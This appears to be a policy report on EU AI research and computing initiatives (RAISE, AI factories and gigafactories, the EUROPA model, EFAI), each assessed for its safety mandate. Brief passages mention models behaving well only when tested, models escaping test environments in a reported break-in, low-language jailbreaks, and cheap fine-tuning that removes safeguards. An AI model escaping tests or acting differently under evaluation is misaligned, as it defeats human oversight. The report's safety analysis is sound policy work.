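At the Dublin summit the Commission also invited companies and foundations to contribute to RAISE. The first to pledge were Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind, Sanofi, the publishers Elsevier and Frontiers, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Contributions can be money, computing time, data, training or access to advanced models. Donors have to show support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review the pledges every year.

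Access to models could be very useful for safety research if it included the weights or internal computations, which interpretability researchers need. Access through a chat window or a programming interface would mainly help scientists who want to use the model. The announcement doesn't say which kind of access the donors will offer.

The pledges are also in tension with the Commission's warning a year earlier, in the science strategy, that researchers who depend on private providers can become locked in to foreign companies' models. Free access to those models can create that dependence. An institute that relied on a company's goodwill might also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings about the company's model, unless the terms protected the institute's right to publish them.

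Mistral, a French AI company, announced at the summit that it would partner with CERN to build what the two describe as the largest foundation model in physics. So CERN itself now has a role in RAISE, which has revived an old argument about the "CERN for AI" comparison.

### Is this a CERN for AI?

Officials have encouraged the comparison. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), on the EU's portal for researchers, describes RAISE as a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'". Hoos and Irgens reject the comparison and describe the Commission's AI in science programme as largely a bundle of Horizon Europe calls. RAISE has a version of only one of their six attributes, the movement of scientists between institutes. It has no treaty, no single site, no independence from the Commission and no long-term funding guaranteed by its members.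 It does not yet have a permanent governing body.

When the advisers proposed EDIRAS in 2024, Hoos told Science|Business that governments could "far too easily" implement a distributed institute by renaming existing initiatives. He was at least partly right. RAISE has new calls with new tasks, but the money for the five AI in science topics comes from two existing sections of Horizon Europe.

Others at the Copenhagen launch were confused. Nathan Benaich, an investor and co-author of an annual report on the AI industry, told Science|Business that he had sat through three sessions on RAISE and still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". He thinks EU investments in AI are always 10 to 100 times too small. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called RAISE "a process rather than a structure". Some attendees feared that projects would not start until 2028 or 2029. The "Science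 for AI" network looks likely to start at least a year earlier than that, but the automated laboratories may not.

Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, said in Copenhagen that RAISE is about "connecting the dots" between existing scientists. The Commission never intended to build a new laboratory. A distributed institute can start sooner because nobody has to agree on a site. It can also involve every member state and avoid buying equipment twice. Kimmo Koski, who coordinates the consortium behind the Finnish supercomputer LUMI, argued in 2024 that expanding what exists is cheaper and better than starting from scratch. A pilot can also grow, as the European Innovation Council did after beginning as a trial within an earlier research programme. A Commission source expected EDIRAS to take the same route, with expansion from 2028.

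The Commission also doubts that Europe should copy American language models. Liviu Stirbat, who leads its unit for AI in science, spoke of a later "moonshot" on physics-based or science-based AI, so that Europe is "not really trying to chase the train now". The "Science for AI" network is supposed to contribute ideas to such projects. Models based on known physical laws might be easier to check than language models, but the Commission has not presented the moonshot as a safety project.

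RAISE's distributed structure has mixed effects on safety. Interpretability and alignment researchers can work well in separate institutes, but work on dangerous models is harder to distribute. The Centre for Future Generations wanted a guarded upper tier for this work, which is difficult to arrange across a dozen universities with their own staff, computers and physical security. It is also unclear who in a virtual institute could veto a project. If one member trained a model that broke out of its test environment, that member would be responsible, and RAISE could not stop the work unless the partners had given it the power to do so.

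A small secretariat is unlikely to have that power, and the new academic advisory board probably won't either. The Commission planned to set up the board by the end of 2025 but was still inviting scientists to apply until 4 September 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). The Commission says the board will help steer AI-powered science and fundamental AI research, and in the strategy it describes the board's job as scientific guidance.

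### The five tests

RAISE already exists and has funding, so a pass here would mean more than it did for the blueprint. The results apply to the pilot, and the grant agreement for the "Science for AI" network could improve several of them.

- Agenda: not shown. "Safe and secure frontier AI" is a priority, but it is too broad to exclude much, and it is missing from the call. The network still has to write its agenda, and a chapter listing problems in alignment or interpretability would be enough to pass.
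- Resources: not shown. The Commission has not reserved any of the €17 million, or of the €600 million for computing time, for safety research. The automated laboratories will have to spend something on safety, but they can decide how much.
- Duties: partly, for the automated laboratories, which need human oversight and security by design. The "Science for AI" call has no rule on training or releasing a model. Horizon Europe projects also go through an ethics appraisal, but that is no substitute for a limit on what a model may do in tests.
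- Oversight: not shown. The Commission can refuse or withdraw funding, but it has not named a body that would examine models and test results and could delay a release.
- Sharing: partly. The networks for materials science and agriculture must share data and models, and the "Science for AI" network should share its results through an EU platform. None of these calls requires a laboratory to report failed safety tests or incidents. The Joint Research Centre's hub could receive such reports if the Commission made them compulsory.

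## Conditions on the use of AI factories and gigafactories

RAISE's researchers, and perhaps those at several of the other proposed labs, will need computers that other organisations run. Much of this computing power would come through EuroHPC, the joint undertaking of the EU, participating states and private partners that buys and runs public supercomputers. Whoever provides the computers can set conditions on their use, even for a research model that never reaches the market and so may escape the AI Act. The EU has set one condition on trustworthiness for its AI factories, but that condition probably does not cover the much larger gigafactories.

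Von der Leyen launched the gigafactory plan in Paris on 11 February 2025 as part of InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI. A €20 billion fund would support centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), these centres will be the world's largest public-private partnership "for the development of trustworthy AI". The announcement covers the fund's risk structure and the number of chips, but mentions no safety conditions for users or safety research. This is weak evidence that no conditions will apply, since they would normally come later, in the legal texts.

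### The eligibility rule for AI factories

An AI factory is a public supercomputer with a data centre and specialists who help people train models on it. There are 19 in 16 countries, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has roughly the capacity of 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024) created the AI factories. Under Article 16(2a), "only proposals for developing trustworthy and ethical AI models, systems and applications" are eligible for access, and the proposals must be in line with "Union values".

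This rule is binding, and an applicant who fails it gets no computing time. But the amendment does not define "trustworthy", say who checks for it or list the evidence an applicant must supply. A reviewer might use the seven requirements of 2019, though a model that behaves well only during testing could largely satisfy them.

The rule could also hinder safety research. A researcher who trains a deliberately deceptive model to study deception is not literally developing a trustworthy model. A sensible reviewer would approve the project anyway, but EuroHPC could remove the doubt by stating that research on untrustworthy models qualifies. Testing models is clearly a legitimate use of the machines, because the Council lists "testing, evaluation and validation" of general-purpose models among their main purposes.

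The rule may not apply to all of a machine's computing time either. It appears in a paragraph on access conditions under Article 17, which concerns the EU's share, and that share cannot exceed half. The host country may be free to allocate the rest under its own rules.

### From application to trained model

Suppose a start-up in Lyon wants to train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which takes just over 10^25 FLOP. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. Training would then take about 7 million chip-hours, or twelve days on the whole of JUPITER.

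The Council requires dedicated access for start-ups and small companies, so a start-up has a good chance of getting some computing time, though perhaps not much. EuroHPC's Governing Board, which represents the Commission and the participating states, sets the access conditions. These could include an ethics or risk review, but neither the 2024 amendment nor the later one for gigafactories requires one. If Horizon Europe funds the project, that programme's ethics appraisal applies separately.

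While training the model, the start-up can ask the factory's specialists for help. Under the 2024 amendment, factories' services include testing and evaluation, and factories are expected to work with the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where developers try out AI products in realistic settings. These services could help a small team that has never tested a model for dangerous capabilities, but the amendment does not require the team to use them.

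Neither amendment requires anyone to examine the finished model, so the start-up can download the weights without any check. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply if it then puts the model on the market, but if it keeps the model only for research, it may never have to test it, even though the public paid for the training.

### What "trustworthy" means for a gigafactory

The ministers dropped the emphasis on trustworthiness when they wrote the rules for gigafactories. In EuroHPC's mandate, the factories form a "pillar for trustworthy and ethical AI", while the gigafactories form an "AI gigafactory pillar". *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150 of 16 January 2026 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* keeps the eligibility rule for the factories but adds no equivalent for gigafactories. The old rule seems to apply only to machines that EuroHPC at least partly owns, and in the current call for gigafactories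 EuroHPC will buy computing time instead.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each site to be "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI". To show this, bidders must give assurances that data will stay within the EU's legal boundaries, that the site will fall under the jurisdiction of EU or national courts, and that foreign entities cannot interfere with it. These assurances protect Europe's autonomy and its companies' secrets but do not cover how a model behaves, so a developer could train a dangerous model in a gigafactory that met all of them.

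The main provisions compare as follows:

| Subject | AI factories, 2024 amendment | Gigafactories, 2026 amendment | Gigafactory tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | A condition of access for users | "Security and trustworthiness" count towards quality of service when EuroHPC chooses operators | A requirement for the site, explained mainly as sovereignty |
| AI Act | Background in the preamble | Background in the preamble | The project must comply with it |
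| Security | Security of the supply chain when buying machines | EU "scrutiny and control" to protect strategic interests | User screening; for sensitive work, the NIS2 cybersecurity rules and "robust physical security protocols" |
| Testing models | A service for users and a main purpose of the machines | No express provision | Auditing tools and "AI guardrails for safety and compliance" within ready-made AI services |

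The security requirements have some safety value because they make a model's weights harder to steal and require operators to prevent unauthorised access between the infrastructure and its customers' data. In the Hugging Face break-in, however, the models being tested carried out the intrusion. A gigafactory with many customers would also need to stop a model from escaping one customer's test environment and accessing another customer's files.

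The guardrails and auditing tools belong to EuroHPC JU's Layer 3, which gives public administrations and small companies ready-made models and applications. This layer would initially account for about half of the time that public authorities buy at medium-sized gigafactories and 40% at large ones. It could help a town hall run a chatbot that complies with the AI Act. An interpretability team would get more use from the lower layers, where it could load a model's weights and examine its computations.

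Each gigafactory will also have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. Access by foreign entities that might threaten the EU's strategic interests requires the body's approval, as do major changes in the site's ownership or purpose. The body has no express power to inspect a model or stop a training run.

### A call still waiting for bids

None of these centres exists yet. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that the Commission opened the call on 30 July 2026 for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of European and national money. Four would be medium-sized, with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents when complete, and three would be large, with at least 100,000.

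In October EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers three weeks before the deadline proves little, since consortia tend to submit complex bids late. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline again for the medium-sized sites, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures, but kept 3 December for the large sites. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* instead gives 30 December for the large sites, and reports that the Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

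Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology sovereignty, called the delay "very regrettable" but hoped projects could start within a year (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)). She pointed to the 77 projects that had earlier expressed interest. Eighteen governments have promised about €3 billion in total, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which cites Politico.

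EuroHPC JU has firm commitments for only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion contribution, enough for a first phase with 25,000 or 40,000 H100-equivalents per site. The other €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget.

### How a safety condition could work

The Governing Board could add a safety condition to the EU's share of access time without another change in the law. Article 12b(14) of the Council of the European Union's 2026 amendment lets the Board determine "the conditions of the Union's access time to AI gigafactories". Such a decision needs the support of the Commission and of at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of their population.

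The simplest version would require projects that receive a large allocation to submit an evaluation report. For example, the board could apply the requirement to any project that needs more than 700,000 H100-hours, a tenth of what the Lyon start-up wants. Chip-hours are a convenient threshold because the operator already measures them and knows the planned total before training starts.

Operators are already expected to make their best efforts to provide an undivided block of computing power for a very large run when public authorities ask for it. Officials will therefore have to discuss these projects one by one, and they could discuss safety at the same time.

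The process might go like this:

1. The start-up submits a test plan with its application and explains how it will isolate the model from the internet and other customers.
2. It receives 30% of its hours, trains an early version and tests that version for the four risks in the Code of Practice, such as help with cyberattacks.
3. An independent evaluator checks the results. EuroHPC then releases more hours, asks for better safeguards or stops the project.
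4. After training, the start-up sends the AI Office a full report, including failed tests. It cannot apply for more time until it has done so.

EuroHPC's main leverage is the computing hours it has not yet provided, and these run out just as the model becomes most capable. A ban on future applications would matter much less to a company that plans only one model than to a lab that trains a new one every year. EuroHPC could therefore also require the company to keep the model's weights on site until the evaluator has seen the report.

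Chip-hours are a poor measure of some risks, because a team can remove the safeguards from a powerful open model with a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it. The board would need a separate rule for projects of any size that remove safeguards or deliberately train dangerous abilities. It would also have to add up each applicant's allocations across sites, or an applicant could split one large run into several small ones.

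The condition would partly duplicate the AI Act for models that developers intend to sell, and one report could satisfy both. It would add the most for research models outside the Act and for open models below the systemic-risk threshold, whose developers may have no duty to keep test results.

### Cost, delay and the private cloud

The computing cost of an evaluation would be fairly small. If tests took 1% of the start-up's 7 million chip-hours, at an assumed price of €2 an hour, they would cost €140,000, compared with €14 million for training. Expert staff would be harder for a small company to find. The factories' support services could help, but someone who did not help to build the model should judge the results.

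Delay is a more serious problem because thousands of chips might stand idle while an evaluator reads a report. Training could continue with a limited number of computing hours while evaluators test a saved copy of the model, but EuroHPC would still need enough qualified evaluators to answer within days, or the condition would soon become a formality.

The hardest objection to such conditions is that developers would use a private cloud instead. Gigafactories already have trouble attracting them. Industry experts say that very few companies want to rent computers to train their own models, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's anonymous sources. They put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running models. If that is right, a rule for large training runs would not affect most demand, but it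 might drive away some of the few training customers.

The objection is weak for the computing time that the EU gives away. Public bodies, certain EU-funded industrial research projects and small companies working on innovation get the EU's share of gigafactory time for free. A start-up that would otherwise pay €14 million has a strong reason to accept some tests.

The objection that conditions would drive users away is much stronger for paying customers, who can easily rent chips elsewhere. Public funding cannot exceed about a third of the investment, so the consortia must raise most of the money themselves and would resist a rule that cost them sales. The EU has nevertheless accepted this risk for the sake of sovereignty, since the tender's user screening applies to a gigafactory's whole capacity, including chips that an American cloud company rents and resells. The EU could extend that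 screening to dangerous uses, though the case for starting with the free public share is better.

### Reserving time for safety research

The board could also help safety researchers directly. Gigafactories must reserve some computing resources for EU-funded research projects and give those projects priority. The 2026 amendment also allows special access rules for projects "considered as strategic for the Union". If the board put AI safety in this category, it could set aside a fixed share of computing resources for it.

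Even a small share of the EU's computing time would be useful. If the EU's time at a large site in its first phase amounted to 17% of 40,000 H100-equivalents, 5% of that would be 340 chips, or about 3 million chip-hours a year. This would support a good deal of interpretability and evaluation work on existing models, though it would not be enough to train the Lyon start-up's model.

### The five tests

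AI factories and gigafactories are computing centres rather than labs, so the tests in this section cover what their rules would add to the safety mandate of a lab that used them.

| Test | AI factories | Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Not shown: a general aim of trustworthy AI, with no list of safety problems in the 2024 amendment | Not shown: the 2026 amendment sets aims for infrastructure and competitiveness |
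| Resources | Not shown: evaluation is a main use, but the amendment reserves no time for safety research | Not shown: reserved time for EU-funded research, with no minimum for safety |
| Duties | Partly: only "trustworthy and ethical" proposals are eligible, but the amendment sets no test | Not shown for models; operators must screen users and comply with the AI Act |
| Oversight | Not shown: the amendment names no body to check models | Not shown: the public governance body can block some foreign users, but has no express power over models |
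| Sharing | Not shown: no duty in the amendment to report failed tests | Not shown: operators must report each year on the use of the EU's time, with no express duty to report safety findings |

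## The Frontier AI Grand Challenge and the EUROPA model

EuroHPC's access rules have to suit thousands of different projects. In the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the Commission promised a large block of EuroHPC's computing power to one consortium for one model, so it could have written safety conditions to fit that model. The only safety condition the organisers announced was compliance with the AI Act, whose requirements depend largely on how the consortium designs the model.

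### What the organisers asked for

The Commission opened the competition on 13 February 2026 and gave applicants two months. AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that organises AI competitions, ran it. The winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year and has to train a model "designed to outperform state-of-the-art systems", according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026).

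The fullest list of requirements is in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) by CINECA, an Italian supercomputing centre and AI-BOOST partner.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Size | At least 400 billion parameters |
| Design | Modular, for example a "mixture of experts" |
| Openness | Open weights and open architecture |
| Law | "Full alignment with the EU AI Act" |
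| Applicants | A private company in the lead, based in the EU and under EU control, with experience of models above 100 billion parameters and of all official EU languages |
| Safety evaluation, red-teaming or risk assessment before release | None listed |

The Commission and EuroHPC JU (2026) do not mention safety tests in their launch announcements either, and neither does DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, in its summary for members, *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. But CINECA also tells applicants to read a separate Guide for Applicants. Such a guide would normally list the judges' criteria, their weights and any compulsory tests, so safety may still have counted towards the score.

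AI-BOOST's previous competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, closed to applicants in February 2024 and asked for models of at least 30 billion parameters. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, winners could either release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A team with doubts about its model could therefore have withheld the weights. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge asks for a model more than ten times as large, and its organisers list open weights as a requirement and mention no alternative.

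### The winner and its progress

On 19 June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The model will be open source and cover all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Domyn, called iGenius until 2025, sells models that banks, governments and manufacturers can run on their own servers. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* suggests that Domyn beat better-known companies such as Mistral because nobody abroad can cut off a model that runs on the customer's own machines.

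The other members are two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation. They had already led the development of Teuken-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model that covers the same 24 languages, according to The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model*.

By late October, Domyn had started training on European supercomputers and planned to present the model in June 2027, just before its year of computing time runs out. Portfolio's *Bármikor lekapcsolhatják Európát az Egyesült Államok gigacégei* (2026) attributes this to a Financial Times interview with Domyn's founder, Uljan Sharka. The model will have about 500 billion parameters, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). On 20 October Domyn also released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model it trained on 13 trillion tokens.

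The schedule leaves little time to fix a safety problem. If testers found a dangerous capability in May 2027, the consortium might have only weeks of public computing time left to retrain the model. The Commission would also be under pressure, because it chose a single winner. The newsletter writer aicentral points out in *Sovereign Compute* that the Commission has no fallback if EUROPA fails to deliver.

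### What Domyn says about safety

Domyn has mostly discussed safety in terms of control and legal compliance. When it won the challenge, Domyn (2026) restated its commitment to "sovereign, transparent and governable AI systems". A month later, in *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026), it presented the AI Act as a competitive advantage. Domyn does not say in either text whether it will test EUROPA for dangerous capabilities or assess its risks before release.

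"Governable" seems to mean that the customer controls the model. Companies that adapt Domyn Large, an earlier model with 263 billion parameters, permanently own their version, including the weights. A bank can then decide who uses its model and for what, which is valuable but does not make the model itself safer.

Domyn appears to have some experience of red-teaming. Distill Intelligence's *Domyn selected by European Commission to lead frontier AI* lists FinRedTeamBench among the company's news. This benchmark puts models under adversarial pressure and scores how severe their failures are. Severity scores are a good idea, because a model that explains how to launder money has failed more seriously than one that misquotes a fee. But the benchmark's name suggests it is about finance, and a general-purpose model also needs tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

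In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 often answered dangerous requests in Zulu or Scots Gaelic that it refused in English. A consortium that promises 24 languages would therefore need to check its safeguards in Maltese and Estonian as well as in English and German, and few evaluators could help.

Domyn and its partners also use the AI Act as a mark of quality. In April 2026 Domyn described Domyn Large as "aligned with the EU AI Act" and said this reflected its commitment to safety. The *Domyn small* page in Microsoft's model catalogue describes a model with 10 billion parameters that "is released under the EU AI Act", wording normally used for a licence.

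The Act probably requires very little for Domyn Small. According to its technical paper, *Domyn-Small* (2026), the model extends an earlier one that the company trained on about 9 trillion tokens. That training took 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, enough to make it a general-purpose model but only about a twentieth of the threshold for systemic risk. The Act's open-source exception probably also applies, because Domyn published the weights under the MIT licence.

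### Two models of the same size, with different duties

The same label could mean many safety duties for EUROPA or almost none, because training compute depends on how many parameters a model uses for each token, which can be far fewer than the model contains.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token while the others stay idle. The parameters that do the work are the "active" ones. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition. It takes about four more to calculate how training should adjust the parameter. The rule of thumb therefore becomes:

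training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose two developers each build a model with 400 billion parameters and train it on 15 trillion tokens. One model is dense, and the other is a mixture of experts with 40 billion active parameters.

- Dense: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP
- Mixture of experts: 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The dense model's training compute is more than three times the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, and the mixture-of-experts model's is about a third of the threshold. These figures are hypothetical but realistic. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, used roughly as much training compute as the first, and DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters active, used roughly as much as the second.

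Both developers could truthfully advertise an open 400-billion-parameter model that complies with the AI Act. But the first would have to meet all the obligations for models with systemic risk, while the second would need only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data to publish its weights.

EUROPA will probably fall below the compute threshold for the AI Act's main safety duties. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* reports that the developers are using a mixture of experts, as the organisers had suggested. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion active parameters. That would be more than a fifth of EUROPA's total, whereas DeepSeek-V3 uses about a twentieth of its own. The Commission encouraged this design because it saves computing power, which also makes the safety duties less likely to apply.

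The size of the prize supports the same conclusion. A 2.5% share of JUPITER alone would be about 600 H100 chips. Running for a year at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, enough to train the mixture of experts twice but only a fifth of what the dense model would need. The whole network is larger than JUPITER, but it would need the equivalent of nearly 32,000 H100s for the winner's share to reach the threshold in a year.

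But Domyn has other computers. It has raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90% of it debt, to expand its Colosseum supercomputer in southern Italy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt*). Clubic puts the machine at 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each is twice as fast as an H100, Colosseum could reach 10^25 FLOP in less than four weeks.

An older Domyn model, Colosseum-355B, may already have exceeded the compute threshold for additional safety duties. Domyn says it trained the model on 11 trillion tokens and then on another 2 trillion, which would have taken about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the model is dense. The company's new flagship could therefore be larger and more capable than Colosseum-355B yet have fewer safety duties.

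EUROPA could still cross the threshold, because compute from later stages also counts, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The mixture-of-experts model in the example would need another 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice what its initial training took, which would be unusually high for these later stages.

EUROPA is more likely to come under the full duties by succeeding, because classification under Article 51 ultimately depends on a model's capabilities, not its training compute. The Commission wants EUROPA to perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". If it does, the full duties should apply. But the Commission's AI Office would then have to judge how advanced the Commission's own prize-winning model is, just when colleagues want to celebrate its release.

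The organisers could have avoided this by requiring the winner to meet the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act regardless of compute. The Act applies to any company that puts a frontier model on the EU market, so aicentral is wrong to list compliance with it among obligations that "privately funded frontier development does not carry".

### Should the consortium publish the weights?

The challenge made open weights a condition of entry, so EUROPA is also a test case in an old dispute over whether developers should publish powerful models.

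The safety argument for publishing the model is that outsiders can inspect it. Someone who could only query a benefits agency's model would have to guess when it will misbehave. With the weights, an interpretability researcher could switch off the internal signals that seem to indicate the model is being tested and see how its behavior changes. She would not need Domyn's permission and could publish an embarrassing result without losing access. European universities cannot afford to train a model of this size, so publication would give them a realistic model to study.

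Sharka bases his argument on independence. He told the Financial Times that a Europe that builds only applications is like a country with excellent factories and no electricity of its own, because foreign suppliers can "switch off the power". Clubic reports one such interruption in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were temporarily unavailable to foreign nationals. A ministry that has downloaded EUROPA will not lose access to it in this way.

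The same property is also the main safety objection, because if no one can switch the model off, the developer can't either. Domyn could publish a corrected version after discovering a fault, but it could not delete the old one from anyone's computer. Control of its smaller models has quickly passed to others. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, for example, Basher17's *Domyn Small v1.0 oQ8* is a modified copy of Domyn Small that anyone can download and run. The copy looks like a harmless technical conversion, but someone could distribute a version without safeguards in the same way.

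Removing safeguards is cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2, in versions of up to 70 billion parameters, for less than $200. They fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of examples of harmful requests being answered.

The model's size offers little protection. By the same calculation as before, fine-tuning the mixture of experts on 10 million tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train it. One H100 could do that many operations in under two hours. Holding the model's weights in their usual format would take at least ten H100s, but a person could rent those for an afternoon for a few hundred euros.

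Developers can build a longer-lasting defence by leaving dangerous material, such as detailed methods for modifying viruses, out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject, which is much harder than getting it to output something it has already learned. But developers have to make this choice before training, and EUROPA's training has begun.

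The harm that publishing EUROPA could do depends on which models people can already download. If EUROPA is weaker than existing open models, criminals have no reason to prefer it, and publishing it would bring the benefits of scrutiny with very little risk. If it is better than all of them, as the Commission hopes, its release could give criminals new abilities. Nobody can know which is the case until the finished model has been tested.

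This makes open weights a reasonable default for EUROPA, but the commitment should allow exceptions. In the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, a lab would publish the weights of ordinary models and restrict the more dangerous ones. CINECA lists no such exception. Taken literally, the requirement would oblige the consortium to publish a model even if tests showed that it could help users develop biological weapons, though officials would presumably intervene.

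A delay between training and publication would preserve most of what both sides want. Domyn could give the weights to a group of independent researchers two months before publication, if they agree to report what they find. The researchers should test the model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. They would have to start in April for a presentation in June 2027. At the €2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 1% of a year's time on 600 chips would cost about €105,000, plus the researchers' pay.

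### OpenEuroLLM, a more open project with less computing power

The EU was already funding open language models before the Grand Challenge. OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, brings together 20 universities, companies and computing centres, coordinated by Charles University in Prague. Its budget is €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe programme. Unlike EUROPA, it has money for staff as well as access to public supercomputers.

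OpenEuroLLM also promises to comply with EU rules and relies mainly on openness to build trust. Its partners aim to publish their documentation, training and testing code, evaluation metrics and, where possible, training data. This would help safety researchers more than weights alone. For example, someone who suspects that a model has memorised an exam could search the training data for the questions. The project's evaluation work seems to focus mainly on how well models perform in different languages. This is useful for comparing a model's abilities in Estonian and French, but it would not show whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

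### The five tests

These results apply to the competition as announced and to Domyn's statements in June and July 2026. The Guide for Applicants or the consortium's agreement with the organisers could improve them.

- Agenda: not shown. The organisers asked for size, performance and openness, and Domyn has named no research problems in alignment, interpretability or evaluation. FinRedTeamBench suggests that it could do some of this work.
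- Resources: not shown. The organisers announced no share of the computing time for safety tests, and the prize contains no money to pay evaluators.
- Duties: partly. The model has to comply with the AI Act, but below the threshold this may require no safety test, and no announced rule would stop a release.
- Oversight: not shown. The AI Office would supervise the model under the Act, but the organisers have named nobody who could delay its publication. CINECA would be a poor choice, since it helps run the competition and Domyn (2026) calls it a "long-time partner".
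- Sharing: partly. Open weights and architecture would give outside researchers a great deal to work with, but Domyn has announced no commitment to report failed tests or incidents.

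## The European Future AI Initiative, a laboratory announced in December 2026

EUROPA will be one company's model, and its public computing time runs out in mid-2027. At about the same time, seven governments hope to open the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a laboratory with its own researchers and perhaps twenty times as many chips. EFAI is the closest Europe has come to the central lab that CLAIRE and the Centre for Future Generations asked for. Its founders have yet to write most of its rules, so they could still give it a safety mandate.

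Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, at a Paris summit about Europe's dependence on foreign technology. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French presidency's press release, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Von der Leyen told the summit that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, as Boursorama (2026) reports.

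### A consortium that owns a laboratory

EFAI would consist of two bodies, a consortium and a laboratory. The states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), an EU legal form for digital projects that at least three member states run together. The consortium would pool computing time from national and European machines. It would also be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit company that would hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them, according to Libnanews.

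A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) has statutes and an assembly of its member states, which appoints a director. The Commission has to approve the EDIC by a formal decision and has promised to help with the application. Each government also has to complete its national procedures before joining, and other states can join later.

This structure could make oversight easier than it is in RAISE, where no central body owns anything. The consortium would be separate from the laboratory's management and supply its public computing time, which it could withdraw from a dangerous project. But shareholders usually appoint managers and approve accounts, and rarely supervise experiments. The Hugging Face break-in was over within a week, and an assembly of seven governments might not have met in that time. The consortium would need an official with the authority to stop a training run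 or test immediately, and the founders have not announced one.

### What the money could pay for

The Élysée values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged about €800 million of this over five years. They include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. The pledges consist of money, computing time and engineering help, and the Élysée has not said how much is cash.

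The cash share matters because computing time can't pay salaries. The private pledge averages €160 million a year. At the €500,000 per employee that the Centre for Future Generations budgeted for its own lab, 30 safety researchers would cost €15 million a year, a little under a tenth of the pledge. If most of the pledge turns out to be chips and engineering help, those researchers would take up a much larger share of the cash.

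The seven governments are also studying whether to provide 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. A year has 8,760 hours, so the calculation is:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running all year

If these were as fast as H100s, they would have nearly half of JUPITER's computing power. At 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year, and a model trained on all of them would pass the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk after 25 days. The Act's research exemption might still cover a model that the laboratory kept purely for research.

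The billion euros may not include all this computing time. At the €2 per hour assumed earlier, five years of it would be worth €1 billion, but only about €200 million of the announced total remains after the private pledge. The founders may have valued the hours far below market price, or left most of them out because no government has committed them yet.

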